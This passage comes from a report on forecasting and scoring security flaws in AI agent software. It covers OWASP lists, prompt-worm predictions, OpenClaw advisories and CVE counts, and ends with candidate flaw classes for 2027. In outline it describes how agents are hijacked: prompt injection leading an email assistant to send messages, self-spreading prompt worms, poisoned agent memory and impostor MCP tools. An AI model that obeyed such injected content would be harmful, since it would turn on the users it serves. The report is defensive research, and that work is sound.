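| OWASP's first list of ten risks for language-model applications | August 2023 | Each risk appears in reported flaws in real products | At least eight did |
| OWASP's 2025 edition of that list | November 2024 | The same | At least seven did |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | December 2025 | Each risk appears in a flaw or demonstration in a real product | At least eight did |
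| Cohen and colleagues: prompt worms will appear in the wild within two to three years | March 2024 | A worm spreads between different people's agents outside a test | No public case; the period ends in March 2027 |
| Suwansathit and colleagues: attackers can target three OpenClaw components that have no advisories | February 2026 | Each component gets at least one advisory | All three did, with six between them by April |
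| Hanel: agents meet every condition for a worm like that of 1988 except density | March 2026 | Unclear without a date or a number | Impossible to score |

### The OWASP lists

OWASP publishes these lists as advice, but developers who use them to decide what to fix are treating them as forecasts. The 2023 list arguably shows the most foresight. Its entry on excessive agency described an assistant that only needed to read email but used a plugin that could also send it, so a malicious incoming email could make the assistant send messages. Few people used agents then, but Kai Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated similar attacks some months earlier, so OWASP was predicting that a known attack would reach real products.

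The 2023 list also included insecure plugin design, which covered add-on tools that accept a model's input without checking it. OWASP dropped this entry in the 2025 edition but kept parts of it under other headings. That edition came out in November 2024, the same month Anthropic released MCP, and MCP servers that didn't check their input became one of the best-documented problems in agent software. A score based only on the current edition would leave out both OWASP's credit for the original entry and its penalty for removing it.

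A list of predicted risks can easily pass a test that only checks whether each one appears. Nearly every type of flaw in Christey and Martin's study had at least one record in 2006. Ranking the risks correctly is harder. All three OWASP lists put prompt injection first, although the agentic list calls it "agent goal hijack". But supply-chain problems were more than twice as common as prompt injection in the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues sorted by hand. OWASP doesn't claim to rank risks purely by frequency, so this isn't clearly a wrong prediction, but it is hard to say what result would count as one.

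Path errors are near the top of almost every collection of agent flaws, yet none of the three lists has a separate entry for them. A developer who checked only for the listed risks could easily have missed them.

The agentic list's predictions were the easiest to make, because researchers had already reported most of its risks by December 2025. Two of its entries, cascading failures and rogue agents, describe how whole systems behave, so vulnerability records provide little evidence about them.

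### Two predictions about worms

The first two years of Cohen and colleagues' forecast passed without a known case, but the forecast period runs until March 2027. SANDWORM_MODE, the package worm that used a fake MCP server, would count only under a loose definition, because it is a program and the forecast was about prompts that models copy.

In the March 2026 post on Hooked on Mnemonics, Hanel argues that agents already have the trust, connectivity and ability to run commands that a worm needs, but lack density, meaning enough connected agents for an outbreak like the 1988 worm or Slammer, which spread through Microsoft database software in 2003. Hanel doesn't say how many agents would be enough, so no outcome could count against the claim, since the absence of a worm could always be explained by density still being too low.

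The internet of 1988 had only about 60,000 computers. OpenClaw passed 200,000 stars on GitHub within weeks of its January relaunch, according to Suwansathit and colleagues. Stars don't measure installations, but the number of agents may no longer be the main obstacle. How often one person's agent acts on messages from another person's agent probably matters more.

A scorable version of Hanel's claim might be that a prompt worm will reach 1,000 agents with different owners by March 2028.

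The history of phones is a warning about arguments from density. In 2009, Pu Wang and colleagues modeled in *Science* how viruses could spread between phones. They predicted that viruses would become a serious threat once one operating system had a large enough market share, because a virus sent by multimedia message could then reach most vulnerable phones within hours. Android went on to run most of the world's smartphones, but no worm of that kind has spread widely among them. Restrictions on what each app can do may be part of the reason. People looking for a precedent for agents will think of the 1988 Morris worm much sooner than a predicted phone epidemic that didn't happen.

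### Three OpenClaw components with no advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues divided OpenClaw into ten components that an attacker could reach. In February 2026 they counted 190 advisories, none of which affected three of the ten components. By 15 April the total had risen to 470, including six for those three components.

| Component | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| The user's operating system | 0 | 3 |
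| The connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 |

They say this confirms that their threat model had the right scope. The result is encouraging because they included these components based on OpenClaw's design, before anyone had reported a flaw in them. A forecaster who relied only on past advisories would have left them out.

But the threat model was meant to list every interface an attacker could use, so it was very unlikely to fail as a prediction. The same team also decided which component each advisory belonged to.

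The number of new advisories makes the result less surprising too. If something has not occurred in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 190 advisories that is 1.6%, enough to expect four or five cases among the next 280. Even if a component accounted for only 0.5% of advisories, its chance of getting at least one among 280 would be

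1 − 0.995^280 ≈ 75%

Advisories often come in batches from one audit, so they aren't independent and these figures are only rough.

Predicting the number of advisories for each component would have been a harder test. If the February proportions had held, OpenClaw's command filter would have received about 68 of the 280 new advisories and its messaging connections about 52. They actually received 31 and 84. The threat model included the right components, but the February counts poorly predicted where most of the new flaws would be.

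### FIRST's forecast and its two starting points

FIRST, the incident-response forum, publishes a yearly forecast of the total number of CVEs, which is much easier to score. Its February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). In June, FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) explains that the count was running more than 46% above the original forecast.

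These numbers don't fit together, because 66,000 is only 11% more than 59,427. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026), by Jerry Gamblin, who co-wrote FIRST's update, probably explains the mismatch. It gives FIRST's original forecast as 43,757, the sum of twelve monthly forecasts. The forecasts for January to April add up to 13,873, and the CVE Program published 20,293 records in those months, 46.3% more.

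If 59,427 CVEs were spread evenly over the year, about 19,500 would appear by the end of April. The actual count was only 4% above that. The 46% error therefore seems to be relative to the monthly forecasts, not the published median.

The monthly forecasts and the median probably came from different models. A total of 43,757 would have been a fall from 2025, but FIRST's Éireann Leverett said a rise was more likely, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). A year earlier, FIRST had forecast at least 51,299 for 2026, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025*.

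### How the count overtook the revision

Gamblin retrained a model on data up to the end of April and projected 65,632 CVEs for the year. He warned that the total could be lower if GitHub finished adding its old advisories. Instead, the monthly counts rose to about three times his projections.

| Month in 2026 | February forecast | May revision | CVEs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,338 | | 4,283 |
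| April | 3,564 | | 5,660 |
| September | 3,690 | 5,736 | 15,074 |
| October | 3,790 | 5,784 | Nearly 17,500 |

DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) gives the September count, taken from the NVD, and reports that the year's total passed 66,000 in mid-September. The October figure comes from Madgula's *100,000 Bugs And Counting* (2026).

Cornelißen (2026) reports the latest totals in *100.000 CVEs*. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs by 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. Both are more than twice the total for 2025. If CVEs kept appearing at October's rate of about 565 a day, the count would pass the top of FIRST's interval in mid-December and end the year at around 125,000.

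A total above the interval wouldn't by itself prove the interval wrong, because such results should happen occasionally. Leverett told Computer Weekly that there was a 10% chance of more than 118,000 CVEs, which is higher than the 5% that a 90% interval normally leaves at each end. But the 2025 total also ended at the top of its forecast range, and two results that high in a row suggest that FIRST's method underestimates growth. FIRST had cited an average error of 7.48% for its 2025 yearly forecasts as evidence of reliability, but accuracy in one year was little help when people began finding flaws differently.

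The upper bound of the February interval was almost four times the lower bound, which makes it hard to plan around, but the interval included 100,000 CVEs. The June estimate used more data and looked more precise, but the CVE count passed it three months later.

### More reporting, or more discovery?

Gamblin wrote in May that two organisations assigning more CVE numbers explained almost all of the excess. GitHub published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly because it gave CVE numbers to advisories that previously had only GitHub's own identifiers. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. Their combined increase of 4,339 is about two-thirds of the 6,420 excess over the monthly forecasts, so "almost all" is too strong. Growth since the previous year also isn't the same as excess over a forecast. Gamblin put the share of CVEs discovered by AI below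 1%.

Six weeks later, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed the rise mostly to AI tools and partly to better record-keeping. APNIC's summary of FIRST's update gives both explanations.

The timing suggests that each was right about a different part of the year. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking ability, on 7 April, but the March count was already 62% above the monthly forecast. More numbering is therefore the better explanation for the early months. It explains the summer much less well, because numbering old advisories for small open-source packages wouldn't produce June's jump in high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 of them that month, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

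By November, VulnCheck's Josh Bressers was attributing most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. His company had credited only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, but many other researchers and companies use AI tools. These sources contain no count of all the CVEs found with AI.

Help Net Security's June article also advised teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load for the rest of 2026, because only a small share of CVEs needed urgent attention. That advice has held up poorly. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to KEV rose 37% in a year while published CVEs rose 105%. The share of flaws that VulnCheck lists as exploited stayed at about 1.4%, but because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also about doubled.

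For agents, a forecast of "more injection CVEs next year" could therefore come true simply because CVEs of every kind increased. Even injection's share of all CVEs may be hard to compare with earlier years. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's researchers found AI changing both the types of vulnerabilities people discover and how quickly they find them.

### Forgotten misses and self-fulfilling forecasts

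A fair score for an earlier prediction has to count every item as originally published, because in hindsight it is easy to remember only the parts that came true. The 2023 OWASP list anticipated insecure plugins, but it also included model theft, which is hard to find in the collections of agent flaws and which OWASP dropped from the next edition.

The six predictions about agents and language-model software probably also make forecasting look more accurate than it is, because people still discuss them but have forgotten many forecasts from the same years that came to nothing. A better test would follow up every forecast from, say, one security conference in 2023.

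A forecast can also increase the number of reports that seem to confirm it. If OWASP names a risk, companies may add it to their scanners and bug-bounty programmes, and analysts gain a label for it. Reports of that risk will then increase even if developers don't make the mistake more often. Adding one check had a similar effect on the counts in *ToFu*. AI strengthens this effect because a researcher can now search thousands of projects for a newly named class at little cost.

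This matters less if the forecast is explicitly about reports, as Christey and Martin's was for cross-site request forgery. A forecast about how often developers make a mistake needs a different measure, such as running the same test on comparable products each year.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If OpenClaw's developers turned on its sandbox by default because of the worm experiments, and no prompt worm appeared by March 2027, Cohen and colleagues' forecast would count as a miss even though their warning had worked. Anyone scoring the forecast should note which defences changed in the meantime.

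To measure the effect of attention, forecasters could write predictions for 20 classes, publish ten at random, and keep the other ten sealed for a year. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed text would prove that they hadn't changed it. If the published predictions came true much more often than the sealed ones, attention probably caused some of their success. Developers would get no warning about the sealed ten, so the method is better suited to minor flaws than to dangerous ones.

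## Writing and scoring a forecast

Earlier predictions about agents were hard to score. A forecaster can avoid that problem by working in a fixed order:

1. Name the class by its conditions, and say whether the forecast concerns conventional or model-mediated recurrence.
2. Fix the set of products, the period and the source that will settle the question.
3. Take a base rate from the closest comparable records.
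4. Adjust it for whether the conditions hold in those products.
5. Adjust it again for how widely people use the products and how hard researchers are looking for the flaw.
6. State a probability, with the date and the reasons.
7. Score it when the period ends.

The first two steps need the most care, because nobody can fairly repair a vague question once the results are in.

### A bad question and a better one

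"Will race conditions become a serious problem for AI agents in 2027?" is a bad question because someone who answered 90% could almost always claim to be right. An academic demonstration or one minor advisory could count as a serious problem, and "AI agents" could cover anything from a shopping chatbot to a Git server.

A better version would be:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will public advisories show that at least three of 20 listed agent products used something that had changed since the user approved it, without asking the user again?

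The forecaster also has to write down some rules before the period starts:

- **Products:** the 20 most downloaded agents, agent frameworks and MCP toolkits on 31 December 2026, with no more than one from each maker.
- **Source:** advisories from the makers or GitHub, and CVE records, with a publication date in 2027.
- **Kind:** conventional recurrence only.
- **Judging:** two people read each description separately, a third settles disagreements, and an advisory too vague to judge doesn't count.

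The threshold is three products because OpenClaw alone makes "at least one" almost certain.

The rules rely on descriptions because CWE labels may be missing. NIST no longer analyses every CVE for the National Vulnerability Database. According to The Hacker News (2026), since 15 April it has prioritised flaws listed in KEV, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a US executive order defines as critical. Flaws in many agent packages probably fall outside all three groups.

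Even a simple count can depend on the source. Greig reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which counts published CVE records, gives 4,275 and 12,252 for the same months. A forecast that the monthly count would grow by a factor of at least 2.5 from January to August would be wrong by Google's count and right by Epoch AI's.

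### A common class: path traversal

Shifat and colleagues found 18 path-traversal labels in 295 advisories, or 6.1%. At that rate, 300 more advisories would contain about 18.

Chance would move the count around even if 6.1% were exactly the true rate. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, would be

√(300 × 0.061 × 0.939) ≈ 4.1

About 95% of results fall within two standard deviations, here between 10 and 26. But the 6.1% is an estimate from a sample of almost the same size. Allowing for the error in that estimate roughly doubles the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and widens the range to about 7 to 30.

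This calculation still assumes that the next 300 advisories will cover similar products and that people will find and label flaws in the same way. Other collections give reasons to doubt these assumptions.

| Collection | Path traversal | Share | Expected in 300 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues, language-model software | 18 of 295 | 6.1% | 18 |
| *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, OpenClaw | 31 of 446 | 7.0% | 21 |
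| He and colleagues, MCP software | 5 of 24 | 20.8% | 63 |

The MCP rate comes from only five records, but a higher rate there would make sense because many MCP servers exist to give a model access to files. The count also depends on which labels are included. The OpenClaw set contains another 15 advisories about following links, and including them would raise the share from 7% to about 10%.

Because advisories arrive in batches, one audit of a single file-handling product could also add ten path-traversal flaws at once.

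A range of about 5 to 50 is therefore more sensible. This is this reference's own estimate, which allows the underlying rate to be anywhere from about half to about twice 6.1%. The forecaster can turn the range into a yes-or-no question, such as whether more than 25 path-traversal labels will appear in the next 300 advisories. A reasonable probability would be about 25%.

### A class with no cases yet

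Suppose a vulnerability class appears in none of the 295 advisories. A forecast of 0% would mean that the class can never appear, which the advisories don't prove. To get a more reasonable figure, the forecaster needs a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before seeing the data.

The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* advisories without a case, the probability of at least one in the next *m* is

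*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* at 295 and *m* at 300, that is 300/596, or about 50%.

The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to rates close to 0% or 100%. Jeffreys wanted a rule that would lead to the same conclusions whether someone expressed the rate as a percentage, as odds or on some other scale. With this prior, the probability is approximately

1 − √((*n* + 0.25) / (*n* + *m* + 0.25))

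which gives about 30% for the same data.

The answers differ so much because 295 advisories without a case are too few to tell a rate of zero from a rate of one in a thousand. Most vulnerability classes are rare, which favours the Jeffreys prior. It gives about a 6% chance that the rate is below 1% before any data are counted, compared with 1% under the uniform prior.

Even 30% is much too high for a class picked at random, and suits only a class that someone has a specific reason to propose. Shifat and colleagues found 99 different CWE labels in their 295 advisories, so more than 850 of the 956 weaknesses in CWE 5.0 didn't appear. If each of those had a 30% chance of appearing in the next 300 advisories, we would expect more than 250 new labels, far more than the 99 found in the first 295.

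### Updating on the conditions

Suppose the forecaster then examines the leading products and finds that all the class's conditions hold. How much this should raise the forecast depends on how much more likely the finding is when a class is about to appear than when it isn't. If the forecaster judges that the conditions would hold in 80% of cases where a class is about to appear and 20% of cases where it isn't, the finding is four times as likely in the first case.

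The update is easiest with odds, which compare the chance of an event with the chance that it won't happen:

1. A probability of 30% gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.
2. Multiplying by four gives 1.71.
3. Converting back gives 1.71/2.71, or about 63%.

The factor of four is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. A factor of two would give 46%, and a factor of eight would give 77%. A forecaster could test the judgement on smartphones or cloud services by comparing how often the conditions held beforehand for classes that appeared there and for classes that didn't.

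A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they started at 30% only because the conditions seemed to hold, that fact can't also justify the rise to 63%. Someone who would have given the class 5% without knowing about the conditions should end up at about 17%.

### Adjusting for exposure and attention

A forecast about developers' mistakes should cover a fixed number of advisories, because a class is more likely to appear when more advisories are published, even if developers make the mistake no more often. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of seeing the hypothetical class at least once rises from 30% in 300 advisories to 43% in 600 and 52% in 1,000. The next 300 advisories could arrive within months, since OpenClaw alone had 602 by mid-May 2026. Epoch AI counted 17,223 CVEs in November 2026, more than five times as many as in November 2025. Forecasts of how many flaws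 a security team will have to handle should cover a calendar period instead.

The mix of flaws is also changing. In *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Woollacott (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw fewer low-risk flaws and more that let an attacker run code remotely. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but were still only 3% of the total. Base rates from 2025 may therefore be too low for classes that lead to code execution, such as command injection.

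New search tools can raise the count for a particular class. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* tested Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, on past OpenClaw flaws. Semgrep flagged a file involved in the flaw for only one of ten check-to-use races with its standard rules, but for nine when rules written for agents were added. For path traversal, the rate rose from 16% to 84%. If other researchers adopt such rules, reports of both classes could increase without any change in the software. The work of checking results may slow such an increase, because only 6 of 50 findings sampled from OpenClaw's current code were real matches.

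There is no standard formula for attention, but a forecaster can at least ask whether a simple, repeatable test could find the class, whether scanners already check for it, and whether product makers pay for reports of it. A base rate from a period when researchers were already looking hard needs little further adjustment.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

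(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the class appears | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, before considering the conditions | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 63%, after considering the conditions | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 63% expects a score of about 0.23 from reporting it. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen the expected score to about 0.31, because the penalty for a confident miss is large.

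A single result is weak evidence of whether 63% was a good forecast, since events with that probability fail to happen more than a third of the time. The forecaster should average the scores over many questions and compare that average with the one from using base rates alone. If the adjusted forecasts score no better, the judgements about conditions and attention are not improving the forecasts.

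It also helps to group forecasts by probability. About eight of every ten forecasts made at 80% should come true, though six or all ten would not be surprising. Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, because one audit of OpenClaw could settle several at once.

### Candidates for 2027

The table applies the procedure to six candidates and splits runaway resource use by kind of recurrence. Each row uses the product list, period, sources and judging rules from the better question, but has its own vulnerability class and kind of recurrence. Every probability is this reference's own estimate, made in early December 2026.

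| Candidate | Kind | At least one of 20 products | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway resource use in ordinary code | Conventional | 99% | 95% |
| Changes after approval | Conventional | 97% | 80% |
| Poisoned memory | Model-mediated | 85% | 50% |
| Runaway resource use through the model | Model-mediated | 65% | 30% |
| Impostor tool names | Conventional | 65% | 30% |
| Downgraded protocols | Conventional | 45% | 20% |
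| Replayed messages between agents | Conventional | 35% | 10% |

**Runaway resource use** in ordinary code is almost certain to continue. It requires a product that lets an outsider trigger a large amount of work with no effective limit. In Shifat and colleagues' 295 advisories, the broad labels for missing limits and uncontrolled consumption appeared 12 and 11 times, respectively. The 446 OpenClaw advisories include another 17 for resource exhaustion.

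The model-mediated version, in which outside text leads an agent to keep calling tools or spending money, is less certain. The agent that used two million tokens overnight got stuck with no attacker involved. Makers can cap spending fairly easily, and some may treat an unexpected bill as a customer-service problem and publish no advisory.

**Changes after approval** have already affected Cursor, where a colleague could replace an approved command. Li, Shu and colleagues describe four OpenClaw flaws in which what the user approved differed from what ran. At least two of these would not count here because nothing changed after approval; OpenClaw interpreted the same command one way when showing it to the user and another way when running it.

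MCP creates more opportunities for this class. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, notes that MCP has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool is the same one the user authorised. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) adds that a server can pass an audit and behave differently later. Clients could store a fingerprint of each tool's definition and ask the user to authorise the tool again if the definition changes, much as package managers use fingerprints to check software they download. The main reason not to forecast above 80% is that makers of coding agents often fix flaws without publishing a record.

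**Poisoned memory** resembles DNS cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a server to store a false address and give it to later users. The agent version requires that an outsider can influence what an agent saves, and that a later task relies on the saved text without checking its source. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, warn that the effect can last long after the original source has disappeared. Unlike a DNS record, which normally expires, an agent's note may have no expiry date.

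AgentWorm has already done this to OpenClaw on a test network. The 50% is perhaps the least reliable number in the table, because makers may classify this kind of flaw as prompt injection or decide it isn't a vulnerability.

**Impostor tool names** have a close precedent in software packages. In 2021, Alex Birsan showed that some companies' build systems would download a public package if it had the same name as a private one. The agent version requires a client that identifies tools by name alone and an untrusted server that can register a name already in use. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) warns that a malicious server could register the name of the client's own file-reading tool and receive calls meant for it.

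This is easy to test for, which makes reports more likely. It is also easy to prevent, because a client can identify each tool by its server as well as its name. Products that already do this don't meet the conditions.

**Downgraded protocols** occur when an attacker gets two programs to use a weak way of communicating even though both support a stronger one. In 2014, the POODLE attack did this to browsers that still accepted SSL 3.0, an encryption standard from the 1990s. In 2027, MCP clients and servers will have to support several versions of the protocol, as well as the registration method that the July 2026 specification deprecated.

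The closest evidence is *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), which found that attackers can abuse the rules that keep MCP compatible with many kinds of software, and that real toolkits are vulnerable to this. These attacks are a broader class than downgrades. MCP's maintainers want to add the paper's detection tool to their conformance tests, which could catch some of these flaws before release.

**Replayed messages** are genuine messages that an attacker copies and sends again, for example to repeat a payment. Network protocols have long prevented this with timestamps or numbers that the receiver accepts only once. An agent would be exposed if it checked who wrote a message but not whether it had already acted on that message. OpenClaw has one advisory about communication between agents, and Suwansathit and colleagues don't identify it as a replay. The probability is low mainly because few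 products yet let agents with different owners send each other commands, and it would need revising if that became common during 2027.

If the estimates for at least three products are well calibrated, their average Brier score should be about 0.16, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. With only seven questions, the actual score could easily be much better or worse.

### What a defender would do at 20% and at 80%

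Suppose a team could prevent a vulnerability class for $20,000, and a flaw of that kind in its own agent would cost it $60,000. If the probability of such a flaw is 80%, prevention would avoid an expected loss of $48,000, so the work is worth doing. At 20%, it would avoid an expected loss of only $12,000, which is less than the work costs. Prevention breaks even at a probability of one third.

A team can't use the table's numbers directly in this calculation, because they concern flaws published in three of 20 products, not attacks on one team. The Next Web reports that the security company VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or about 1.3%, which was close to the rate for all flaws in the period. If a class produced 20 published flaws, each with an independent 1.3% chance of exploitation, there would be about a 23% chance that attackers would exploit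 at least one. Attackers have had less time to exploit recent flaws, so the true figure could be higher.

The forecast for changes after approval is 80%, so a team should act before its own supplier publishes an advisory. It could turn off permanent approvals in shared projects, require the agent to ask again whenever a command or tool definition changes, and make that a condition of buying a new agent. It could also test each update by approving a harmless entry, changing it and checking whether the agent asks again.

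The forecast for downgraded protocols is 20%, so cheap, reversible steps make more sense. The team could record which protocol versions its agents use, turn off any that nobody needs, and decide who would disable the others in an emergency. It could also reconsider after the first advisory for any of the 20 products. Building a custom gateway to enforce the newest version would probably be premature, unless the agents handle something like payments. If a downgrade could cost $1 million, a 20% chance of one in the team's own system would justify spending up to $200,000 to prevent it.
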